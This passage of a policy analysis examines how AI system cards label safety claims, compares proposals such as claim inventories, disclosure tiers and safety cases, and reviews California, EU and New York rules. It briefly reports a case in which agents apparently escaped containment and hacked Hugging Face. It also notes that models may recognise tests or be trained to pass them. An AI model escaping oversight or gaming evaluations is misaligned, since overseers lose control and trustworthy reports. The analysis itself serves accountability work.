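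Uncertainty about the technology is a much better excuse for revising commitments than for revising them unclearly. Anthropic could reasonably have decided that it could no longer promise to pause, and it explained that decision in detail. But listing the other commitments it had changed required no knowledge of future models.

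## Proposals for showing what a claim rests on

A developer's staff know which sentences in a finished system card came from a test and which came from a committee, and several proposals would have them tell readers. STREAM (the checklist for biology tests) and audit cards cover who ran a test and how. Other proposals cover what the developer claims on the basis of the test.

### An inventory of claims

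Vishwarupe and colleagues want researchers to attach a claim inventory to any paper that makes a safety claim about a frontier model. For each claim, the researchers would state what it covers, what material an outsider would need to evaluate it, and what uncertainty remains. They would also assign each claim to one of three disclosure tiers.

| Tier | When it applies | What outsiders see | What the claim can support |
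|---|---|---|---|
| 1, public | publication adds no serious risk | prompts, code, scoring rules and model version, enough to rerun the test | ordinary scientific conclusions |
| 2, controlled | publication would be risky, but confidential review is possible | a panel or approved auditor sees the material, and the public gets a summary and the reasons for redactions | strong conclusions with stated limits |
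| 3, restricted | even confidential review is impossible | the claim and the reasons for secrecy | background only |

Researchers could still publish a tier 3 claim, but they couldn't use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or that its safeguards are adequate. Anthropic, for example, has redacted most of its measures of how much AI speeds up its research. If no outsider could read them, the company's finding of no sustained doubling would count only as background. Tier 2 looks feasible for this kind of evidence, because METR has read a private version of one of Anthropic's risk reports.

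Each inventory includes a scope statement giving the model version, test setting, surrounding software and known uncertainties. Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate this with an invented paper. Its main claim, based on 2,400 secret prompts, is that a model stays below a threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction. A confidential panel accepts the claim with three caveats: the AI judge disagreed with human graders on about 8% of a sample of 200, the model had no agent tools, and nobody checked whether it recognised the test.

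The first caveat could matter a lot. If the judge's 8% error rate holds for the full set, it got about 190 of the 2,400 gradings wrong, but with a sample of 200, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 13%. A reader who also knew how close the model came to the threshold could work out whether that many errors might change the verdict.

This proposal would identify verdicts whose basis no outsider has seen. It would be less useful for assessing the claim that "GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol", because OpenAI has published many of the results behind that claim, but it is unclear how OpenAI weighed them.

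The proposal also applies only to papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and developers don't need a conference's approval to publish a system card. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that developers submit their most significant technical work to the conference for the prestige of peer review. That may be true of research papers, but a product launch doesn't depend on that prestige. A developer could easily add an inventory to a system card, but the panel would be harder to copy because its power comes from the conference's ability to reject a paper.

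### Who reported a score, and for which model

Reuel and colleagues designed Evaluation Cards as both a format and a database. Each score has a tag showing whether the developer, an outsider or both together produced it, and a flag if more than one party has reported it. Each score also has a full path specifying what was measured. In their example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" refers to accuracy on the advanced questions in MATH-500, one version of the benchmark, as listed by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

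Researchers and policymakers see the same record worded differently. If the prompting details are missing, a researcher sees a list of the blank fields, while a policymaker sees the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

Evaluation Cards would show when a narrow score is presented as a broad one, and when a score that readers might think came from an outsider came from the developer. OpenAI's 99.79% for resistance to prompt injection, for instance, would carry a developer tag. But Evaluation Cards have no place for a statement such as "the risk is low", so they would not reveal most of the mismatches in the two September cards. The tag also depends on contributors accurately describing their relationship to the developer.

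Even an accurate score may belong to a different version of the model from the one people use. Audrey Tang, who was involved in setting up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, wants to make this checkable without publishing the model. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!*, proposes three steps:

1. The developer publishes a hash of each released version, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if the files change.
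2. It runs the system card's tests inside secure hardware that keeps a complete, unalterable record.
3. It deposits a copy of the model with a third party, who opens it on a schedule fixed in advance, for example once public models have overtaken it on every tracked risk.

Anyone could then check the old results. This would catch a developer that tested one version and released another, or that left out unfavourable transcripts. It would also show which version of Mythos 5.1 METR had tested. The last check comes long after the release decision, though it could still deter cheating. None of the steps shows whether the test was good.

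### From the evidence to the verdict

Safety cases are the oldest of these ideas. They began formally in the British nuclear industry in 1965 and have since spread to healthcare, high-rise buildings and machine learning in cars, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). The writer of a safety case starts with a main claim, such as "this reactor is safe to operate", and breaks it into smaller claims until each one can rest on evidence. At each step, an argument explains why the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one. Engineers often draw the result as a diagram and keep it up to date while the system is in use.

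*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts the parts of a safety case into types. A claim may be that the system is safe, that it is safe under stated constraints, or that it is safe because of what the model is unable to do. The types of argument include comparisons with another system and appeals to standards.

In a safety case, OpenAI would have to support the claim "better aligned than Sol" with a comparative argument that connects each test to the claim, explains why the tests together represent alignment, and addresses any results that favour Sol. A safety case would therefore expose the most common mismatch in the September cards, a judgement drawn from several tests but stated as fact.

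*Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objects that people who set out to write a safety case are already arguing that the model is safe. The company would probably go ahead even if they failed, so the writers would be under pressure to make the safety case look good. Redwood Research prefers a risk report that collects the evidence on both sides, including incidents, broken commitments and interviews with staff. Such a report wouldn't have to state a level of risk.

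Redwood Research also gives arguments against its own view. One is that the burden of proof should be on the developer, and another is that a developer can avoid looking for bad news. A third is that "nobody has found compelling evidence of danger" sounds like permission to continue, even where "the company can't show that this is safe" would sound like a reason to stop. Redwood Research agrees about the burden of proof but expects that developers would write bad safety cases. It would accept a safety case inside a risk report, with outsiders criticising it. That seems the best arrangement, because readers would get both the developer's argument and the evidence that doesn't fit it.

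A safety case can still hide choices made in the tests. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's Astra card. Astra sometimes refused dangerous tasks in capability tests, and OpenAI counted the refusals as successes. This is cautious because it assumes the model could have done the tasks. Suppose a model solves 20 of 50 tasks, fails 20 and refuses 10. Its score is 60% if refusals count as successes, 50% if the tester leaves them out, and 40% if they count as failures. All three scores are measured, but the choice among them depends on whether the tester would rather overestimate a danger or miss one.

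Martino Lena's other examples are OpenAI's decision to release Astra although its reasoning had become harder to monitor, and Anthropic's decision not to give the UK AI Security Institute early access to Mythos 5.1. She proposes that the EU's AI Office publish a list of the points in a model's life where such choices arise. Each developer would then record what it decided at each point and why. The Office wouldn't prescribe the decisions, but it could compare developers and challenge those that differ from the rest.

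This would catch value judgements that read like technical methods, which the other proposals mostly miss. The list would be hard to draw up, though. Almost every test setting involves a choice, so a complete list would be unmanageable, but a developer could answer a short one with standard phrases.

### Badges, audits and medical evidence

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, uses badges to show what a paper's claims rest on. Its *Artifact Review and Badging* describes separate badges for papers whose code and data are publicly available, papers whose materials have passed an independent review, and papers whose main results another team has obtained. A paper can have any combination of these badges. For example, it can have the badge for independent review even if its materials stay private.

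That separation would work well for system cards, because the label "measured" doesn't show whether readers can get the test, whether an outsider has examined it, or whether anyone else has got the same result. But an ACM badge covers a whole paper, and a system card can contain dozens of claims with different support. The third badge, for getting the same result, also requires a result that another team can obtain, which a claim like "the risk is low" doesn't provide.

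In 2020, ACM swapped the meanings of "reproduced" and "replicated" to match wider scientific usage. "Replicated" had meant that another team got the result using some of the authors' materials. ACM now calls this "reproduced", as sysartifacts' *Badges* shows, and puts a version number on each badge. Labels for safety claims would also need version numbers in case their meanings change, and preferably a plain sentence beside each label.

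IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard for audits of non-financial information, sets two levels of assurance, each with its own wording for the auditor's conclusion. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to give an opinion that the information is correct in all important respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only whether anything came up that suggests the information is wrong. An auditor who can't get enough evidence for either level has to decline to give a conclusion or withdraw.

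The form of the sentence therefore depends on how much work was done. METR's findings on Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic called "consistent with" its own assessment, are closest to the limited form. A rule like the auditors' would stop a developer from presenting them as a positive opinion. The standard also treats omissions as misstatements, and labels alone would not reveal omissions.

Auditors need suitable criteria before they start. IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) gives a reporting framework from a recognised organisation as an example of such criteria. AI developers mostly write their own thresholds and leave themselves discretion in applying them. An auditor could check whether a developer followed its procedure, but would have trouble giving an opinion on whether a rating of "low" is correct.

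Medicine uses a system called GRADE, common in clinical guidelines, to assess evidence that is incomplete and of mixed quality. Experts rate the certainty of the evidence about each outcome from high to very low. Traditionally, evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. Experts lower the rating for problems such as bias, small samples, conflicting results, or patients who differ from the ones in question, and can raise it for a very large effect. They decide separately whether to recommend the treatment strongly or weakly.

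Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 is below its higher biology threshold rested partly on a small planning exercise and on the opinions of experts who disagreed. A GRADE panel would probably rate the certainty of that conclusion as low. Anthropic could still defend its decision, but the rating would show readers that the evidence was weak.

GRADE works best when several independent teams have studied the same treatment. A new AI model may have only one set of tests, all from its developer, and may be out of date within months. Unlike a drug, the model may also be able to detect that it is being tested.

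### Four claims, rewritten

Suppose that Heron, the invented model, goes on sale on 2 April with this summary in its system card:

> Heron refuses 96% of harmful requests. It cannot carry out a cyberattack without human help. Outside experts have confirmed that its biology filter holds. Heron does not deceive its users.

Here are the same four claims with their support shown.

| Claim | Label | Source | Evaluator and date | What would change this |
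|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron refused 481 of the 500 harmful requests in our test. | measured | section 4, with prompts and settings | developer, 3 March | fewer than 470 refusals when someone repeats the test |
| Our safety committee judges that Heron could not carry out a cyberattack without human help. | declared, tests noted | section 5, where Heron solved 37 of 80 hacking exercises | safety committee, 20 March | one complete attack on a practice network without help |
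| The Alder Institute's testers found no way past Heron's biology filter in 30 hours. | attested | Alder's own statement, annex B | Alder Institute, 14 March | a successful attack, or any later change to the filter |
| Heron does not deceive its users. | unsupported | none | none | any test of deception |

A bank that wants a model for its customer helpline could conclude from the original summary that Heron had passed four checks, one of them run by outsiders. The second version shows that nobody has reported checking for deception, which is probably what the bank cares about most. It also shows that Heron answered 19 of the 500 harmful requests, and the bank can look up which ones.

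Readers can now see who made the cyberattack claim and why. A security specialist might think that a model able to solve 37 of 80 exercises is more dangerous than the committee believes, but both know what result would settle the disagreement.

The dates matter most for the third claim. Suppose the developer updated the biology filter on 25 March, a fact given elsewhere in the card. The Alder Institute tested the old filter, so its finding no longer applied by the time Heron went on sale. The original sentence left this out, although every fact needed to work it out was available.

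Three of the four original sentences were mismatches. The third was a mismatch because the institute had confirmed only that its testers failed to get through. In the new version, three sentences read as findings, and only the one about deception lacks support. If the developer had to print "unsupported" next to that sentence, it would probably delete the sentence or run a test.

The last column would be the hardest to fill in for a real card, since none of the reports that Reed and colleagues scored named such a result.

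### Publishing evidence or checking claims

Some researchers think it is too early for labels and audits. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that developers' claims about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and developers may have trained their models to do well on the alignment tests. No developer's public claims cover all the important questions. She argues that developers and outside investigators first need to provide far more concrete evidence, with the investigators publishing as much of it as they can.

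Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, expects three benefits. Developers could copy each other's safety methods, which they now find hard to share privately. Scientists outside the companies, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than the companies from faster progress, could help write standards. And readers could judge the evaluators, because they would see the evidence as well as the conclusion.

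Brundage and colleagues, who propose the AI Assurance Levels, argue that transparency alone cannot produce well-founded trust. Many important details are legitimately confidential, and most readers couldn't interpret them. Public documents also rarely show whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. Companies already share confidential information with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms. An AI auditor could work under similar terms, publishing its conclusion and giving the full report to the company's board and sometimes a regulator.

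In practice, developers follow a third position and decide for themselves what to withhold for safety or commercial reasons. Even Redwood Research, which wants much more disclosure, accepts that detailed risk reports with outside review would be "somewhat expensive and complex". Developers that see themselves in a race also have a reason to resist anything that delays a release.

The first two positions are closer than they sound. Cotra accepts some redactions and notes that METR didn't publish its prompts or code when it investigated the Hugging Face incident. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to include the auditors' reasoning. In *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck identifies the difference between them as whether a report's conclusion depends on facts that the report doesn't state. Buck calls relying on unstated facts "evidence-laundering", without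 meaning it as a criticism, and thinks the main strategic question is when to do this instead of publishing the facts.

Cotra is largely right that verdicts such as "low" are too vague to check, and Chaudhury's audit also found that ambiguous wording was a common failure. But some important claims are definite enough to check. For example, METR found an error in Anthropic's summary of its staff survey on Opus 4.6, and anyone could have found it if Anthropic had published the anonymous answers.

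The evidence is mixed on how much has to stay secret. Redactions removed nothing important from METR's pilot report on four companies, except where noted, but they removed most of the best evidence from METR's October study of Anthropic. The reason for secrecy also matters, because publishing prompts about biological weapons could endanger everyone, while publishing figures on research speed would mainly reduce the developer's advantage. Stating the reason for a redaction lets readers tell which of these harms it is meant to prevent.

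Evaluators also have information to keep private. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements protect it particularly badly. Publishing all the evidence would ruin some of the tests that produced it, because a developer that learns a test's questions can train on them, deliberately or not.

Readers can rely on a conclusion without seeing the evidence only if they trust the evaluator's judgement as well as its honesty. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show that an evaluator with private access can find errors that the public can't. They also show that a short statement such as "the risk is low" can leave out a more surprising conclusion.

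**How much time would review take?** Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate 40 to 60 hours of panel time for each paper under confidential review. At that rate, reviewing all 28 models on Free Systems' list, which covers 18 months, would take 1,120 to 1,680 hours, less than one full-time reviewer would work in that period. The rate is surely too low for a system card, which is longer than a conference paper and covers more kinds of risk. METR needed 11 weeks to study one kind of risk at one company, or about 1,760 hours if its team had four full-time members.

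Labeling claims costs much less than auditing them in depth. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 had 74 safety claims by one count, and at ten minutes each, one employee could label them in about 12 hours. Cost is therefore a reasonable objection to deep audits before every release, but a weak objection to labels.

Under the tier system, a claim that no outsider can check can't support a release. This gives developers a reason to disclose more, but Buck points out that a rating that assumes the worst when evidence is missing can't be taken at face value. The website AI Lab Watch initially rated Google poorly on security because the company had disclosed little, and some Google DeepMind staff found the site less credible as a result. It is safer to write "not shown" than "unsafe", and the tiers allow this because they limit what can be concluded without giving the model a bad score.

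For claims about losing control of AI, Cotra's order seems right. An auditor can't do much with a claim that risk is "low" until someone has defined the word, and publishing evidence would help people define it. Security claims are different because they can be definite even though the details can't be public. An auditor can check who can open a model's files before the science of alignment is settled.

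### How labels could mislead

A developer has a reason to aim for any label that affects its reputation. Suppose a system card has ten claims, four of them measured. If the developer adds 30 benchmark scores, the measured share rises from 40% to 85% (34 of 40), but the other six claims are no better supported. A developer could also fill in "what would change this" with something that will never happen.

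The template in Samadi's *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (2026) faces the same problem. It scores how well a document supports a claim in eight categories, and a developer could mention all eight without offering stronger evidence. Samadi therefore gives credit for the connections between categories. For instance, a threshold has to lead to a decision, and a safeguard has to be tied to the risk that remains. This makes the template harder to game, but someone independent still has to do the scoring. Reuel and colleagues reduce the temptation to game the results by giving no grades or rankings. The simplest way to protect the four labels from gaming is to report them claim by claim, with the verdicts listed first, and never as a single percentage.

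Labels may also encourage developers to favour whatever is easy to measure. If "declared" looks like a failing grade, developers may run more multiple-choice tests and spend less time on interviews, incident reviews and expert judgement, which are often more informative. In medicine, the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer in people is observational, so a system that accepted only randomised trials would have excluded it. GRADE partly addresses this problem by making an allowance for very large effects.

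The disclosure tiers avoid much of this problem because they depend on who can see the evidence, not on its type. A staff survey could qualify for tier 1 if the developer published all its questions and answers, while a benchmark score from secret questions might reach only tier 3. Using the tiers together with the labels would reward developers for documenting their judgements as well as for running tests.

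Readers may also take "measured" to mean "true". The closest evidence comes from an auditing experiment. *Managing Expectations* (2025) found that MBA students standing in for ordinary investors could tell limited assurance from reasonable assurance, but adjusted their confidence too little compared with experienced auditors. If readers of system cards are similar, they will notice the labels but still give too much weight to the weaker ones.

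Samadi's template deals with this by rating documentation and confidence in the evidence separately. A commitment by OpenAI to publish its test results gets 61 out of 100 for documentation and "medium" for confidence. More specific wording may help more. "The developer ran this test once, on an earlier version" takes up only one line and is harder to mistake for "true" than "measured" is. Researchers could test this in a small experiment by showing one group the original Heron summary and another the labelled version, then asking both how likely Heron is to deceive a customer.

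## What the law requires

Claim inventories, disclosure tiers and audit cards are voluntary, but the law now requires some of what developers used to publish by choice. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU's rules since 2 August 2026, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three require developers to publish or file statements about severe risks. Only the EU's rules call for much of the evidence behind those statements, and most of that evidence goes to a regulator.

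### California's framework and release report

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, security and the risks of using its models internally. SB 53 doesn't set the thresholds or specify what a test has to show.

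A large developer must also publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps the developer took under its framework. A system card can serve as this report.

The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have contributed by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Much of a typical system card, such as scores for answering health questions, falls outside this definition.

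Suppose the card for Heron, the invented model, contained only this on severe risks: "We tested Heron under our framework and judged the risk to be low. One outside evaluator took part." The attorney general might call that too thin to be a summary, but nothing in SB 53 requires a score, a sample question or the evaluator's name, so a declared claim is enough. The legislature's findings call for "standardized, and objective reporting", which is more than the law's duties require. SB 53 requires developers to disclose only the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, so a developer can comply without revealing what the evaluators found.

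An earlier version of the bill would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers complied with their own safety protocols, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, but the final law doesn't require them. Another analysis, from the California Legislature, lists further changes, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Legislators also removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosures. Large developers now send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the public can't request them.

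SB 53 allows a developer to redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Readers can therefore see that something is missing, but they still have to take the developer's word for what the redacted evidence shows.

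Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The justification has to explain why the framework changed, but it doesn't have to list what changed. Louis Zhu found in *Silent Revision* that developers' accounts leave most material changes unclear or unmentioned, and wants the law to require a list. SB 53 also doesn't define a material change or require developers to keep old versions online. Anthropic's separate compliance document has a change log covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but the company has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers can't check the log against them.

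### False statements and good faith

SB 53 bars developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It also bars large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban has an exception for developers that made a statement honestly and had reasonable grounds for it at the time.

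This part of SB 53 comes closest to dealing with mismatches, the judgements that developers word as test results. If Heron's developer wrote "Heron gives novices no meaningful help with biological weapons" based on a committee meeting, the sentence might be true and still make readers think someone had tested it. The attorney general could argue that this is misleading about how the developer manages risk. The developer could answer that it believed the sentence and had reasonable grounds. A record of those grounds would help the developer, but SB 53 doesn't require it to publish them.

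The good-faith exception in SB 53 applies only to statements. The law separately penalises a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, and its text contains no such exception for that. This matters for the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI and a watchdog group read the same passage of OpenAI's framework differently. If a court preferred the watchdog's reading, OpenAI might still be able to defend its sentence about "activating the associated safeguards" as an honest and reasonable interpretation, but that defence wouldn't excuse leaving out safeguards that the framework required.

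The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For any company that counts as large, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. The law also bars smaller developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them.

### The EU's model reports

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must evaluate it with standardised, state-of-the-art methods and must carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. California's law does not itself require testing, but it does require a summary of whatever assessment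 the developer's framework calls for.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, spells out how to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, and a company that doesn't sign has to show compliance in some other way. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, the provider writes a Model Report that includes:

- the results of its risk analysis, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
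- a detailed justification for accepting the remaining risks, including the safety margins
- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- an account of how the provider decided to go ahead, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision

All three biology reports that Reed and colleagues scored lacked two of these items, the samples and the conditions. The provider still declares a verdict such as "the risk is acceptable", but it must give its reasons and say what would invalidate them.

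The public may not see any of this. The provider sends the full report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, normally by the time it releases the model. It can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report first. It has to publish only a summary, and only as far as that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. It may also remove commercially sensitive material.

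The chapter also requires qualified, independent outside evaluators to test the model, with two exceptions. A provider can do without them if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if the provider searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of such a search. The provider must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. If evaluators did take part, the provider must attach any reports they have made available, as far as confidentiality permits, and explain why it chose those evaluators. This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring attestation. Readers outside the AI Office may still see only the provider's summary of the evaluators' conclusions.

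According to Martino Lena, the Commission has been able since August to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, which can include withdrawing a model from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches. These include giving incorrect or misleading information in response to a Commission request. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million.

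Martino Lena's main reservation is that the Code requires justifications but lets providers decide what counts as an adequate one. A provider could therefore comply while disclosing little. This is a weakness, though the Commission can ask for more and a reader of a system card can't. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

### New York in 2027

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out stricter than California's SB 53 and ended up close to it. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amendments removed the requirement for a yearly independent audit and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable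 risk of critical harm. The amended law uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, copies its framework requirements from SB 53, and requires the same kind of release report. Cooley doesn't mention whether the amended law has a rule on false statements.

New York will be tougher in some other ways. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and the maximum penalty will rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers will also have to file a statement about their ownership and help fund the regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

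That office can write further rules, including "additional reporting or publication requirements". It could therefore require developers to publish their test settings or label their judgements without a new law, which no agency can do under SB 53. The office is still small. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported on its first full-time employee in September. The office opened registration on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), which adds that a similar law in Illinois starts in 2027. A week later the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Congress could still override the state laws, and the White House has urged it to.

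### The duties and the four labels

The table shows the weakest kind of support that would satisfy each duty. A developer can always offer more.

| Duty | Where it applies | Weakest support that would do | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | California; New York from 2027 | none, since a framework is mostly promises | public |
| Summarise risk assessments and their results at release | California; New York from 2027 | declared | public |
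| State how far outside evaluators were involved | California; New York from 2027 | declared | public |
| Justify a material change to the framework | California | declared | public |
| Summarise risks from internal use | California; New York from 2027 | declared | state regulator |
| Evaluate the model and document adversarial testing | EU | measured | AI Office |
| Provide evaluation results with random samples | EU, signatories of the Code | measured | AI Office |
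| Justify accepting the remaining risk | EU, signatories of the Code | declared, with reasons and the conditions that would defeat them | AI Office |
| Have outsiders test the model | EU, signatories of the Code | attested, with two exceptions | AI Office |

None of these laws requires a developer to mark which sentences in a system card are test results and which are judgements. A developer can meet every public duty in the state laws without making a measured or attested claim. Developers that publish long cards full of test results, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, go well beyond what California requires.

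### The proof that wording implies

US advertising law has a much older rule about claims that sound better proved than they are. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, set it out in a 1984 policy statement on substantiation. An advertiser must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. If the advertisement states or implies a particular level of proof, with a phrase such as "tests prove" or "studies show", the advertiser must have at least that much proof.

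When an advertisement doesn't imply a particular level of proof, the FTC decides how much is reasonable. It considers the type of claim and product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting proof, and how much proof experts in the field would expect. A false claim that a model can't help build a weapon could have terrible consequences, so the FTC would presumably expect a lot of proof, although the cost of testing is a reason to require less.

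Under this doctrine, a claim's wording determines how much proof the developer needs, so the doctrine is well suited to cases where the wording and the evidence don't match. "Our safety committee judges the risk to be low" implies that a committee met and had sensible reasons. "GPT-6 Astra is significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" probably implies that tests showed it. OpenAI did run tests, so the dispute would be over whether tests on difficult conversations can support such a broad claim. With no test or reasoning behind it, "Heron does not deceive its users" would fail even the ordinary standard.

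A company can also mislead by leaving out unfavourable information. In 2015 a federal appeals court largely upheld the FTC's case against POM Wonderful, a juice company that had promoted favourable medical studies without disclosing less favourable results. A launch post that gives a perfect benchmark score but leaves out the system card's warning about that score could also mislead in this way.

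But the doctrine requires the developer only to have proof, not to publish it. A claim published without evidence could therefore be lawful if the developer has test results that support it. The doctrine could make developers more careful about wording, but readers would learn what a claim rests on only if there were an investigation.

The FTC does not appear to have applied the doctrine to a system card. Its AI cases have involved simpler product claims. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, although testing found it only 53% accurate on general text. A figure like 98% is easier to check with a test than a claim of "low risk". In 2024 the FTC brought a case against IntelliVision for claiming, without adequate evidence, that its facial recognition software was free of racial and gender bias.

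A system card would be harder for the FTC to challenge for other reasons too. The developer could argue that it is a technical report, not an advertisement. The FTC also has to show that a claim was likely to affect customers' decisions, and a company choosing software for its accounts department may not care whether the model could help with virology. The launch post is an easier case because it is plainly marketing. Claims about privacy or prompt injection would be easier still, since customers bear those risks themselves.

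States have their own laws against deceptive practices and can sue without the FTC. PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive over ChatGPT under one such law in June 2026, seeking up to $10,000 per violation. Florida also brought other claims, including negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation.

### The first year in California

SB 53 follows an approach called "trust but verify". The state trusts developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies then check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, reviews this approach a year after the law passed. It aims to guide the people implementing SB 53, in California and elsewhere, rather than to score each company's compliance.

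Ziosi and the other contributors call SB 53 a critical first step but want California to strengthen its ability to evaluate models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also identify choices that are still open, including how detailed a framework has to be. A more detailed framework gives an outsider more to check. Several contributors have since changed jobs, including one who joined Anthropic and one who joined OpenAI, both regulated companies, and one who joined the regulator, California's Office of Emergency Services. These moves don't discredit the report, but readers should know about them.

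The verification side of the approach looks weak so far. SB 53 gives the state no power to test a model, and its definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was serious, but it may not clearly meet either condition.

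The state has therefore used older legal tools. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026) says his office is also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. He sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of obstructing its investigation and developing models without adequate safeguards.

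The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other laws, so the case could still involve SB 53.

The complaint is largely about declared claims. According to the state, OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, in environments strong enough to contain the models. The state alleges that these statements were misleading because OpenAI missed signs for several weeks that its agents had escaped, and it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations.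 But the case shows how a company's declared claim about its own practice, which readers could at first only take on trust, can become checkable once something goes wrong and a state can demand the records. Even then, checking isn't easy. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

Four nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX a few days earlier. They too relied on the unfair competition law, as the title of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) indicates. Private groups can't collect SB 53's penalties, and California doesn't appear to have imposed any so far.

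### Does liability make developers vaguer?

Some critics of SB 53 worry that a ban on false statements gives companies a reason to keep quiet about catastrophic risk. The ban doesn't penalize a developer for declining an interview, and "we take safety seriously" is much harder to prove false than "no tester got past the filter in 30 hours".

The good-faith exception should reduce this pressure for anyone with reasonable grounds for what they write. It also gives developers a reason to make clear when they are stating a judgement. "The risk is low" can turn out to be wrong, but "We judge the risk to be low, for these reasons" is false only if the company didn't hold that judgement or invented the reasons. Writing this way would reduce mismatches, though "we believe" without any reasons might give some of the same protection.

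SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise its assessments and their results in the release report, so it can't stay silent about them there. The summary can still be vague, because the law sets no minimum level of detail. The worry that developers will stay silent is therefore most plausible for blog posts, interviews and anything else they publish voluntarily.

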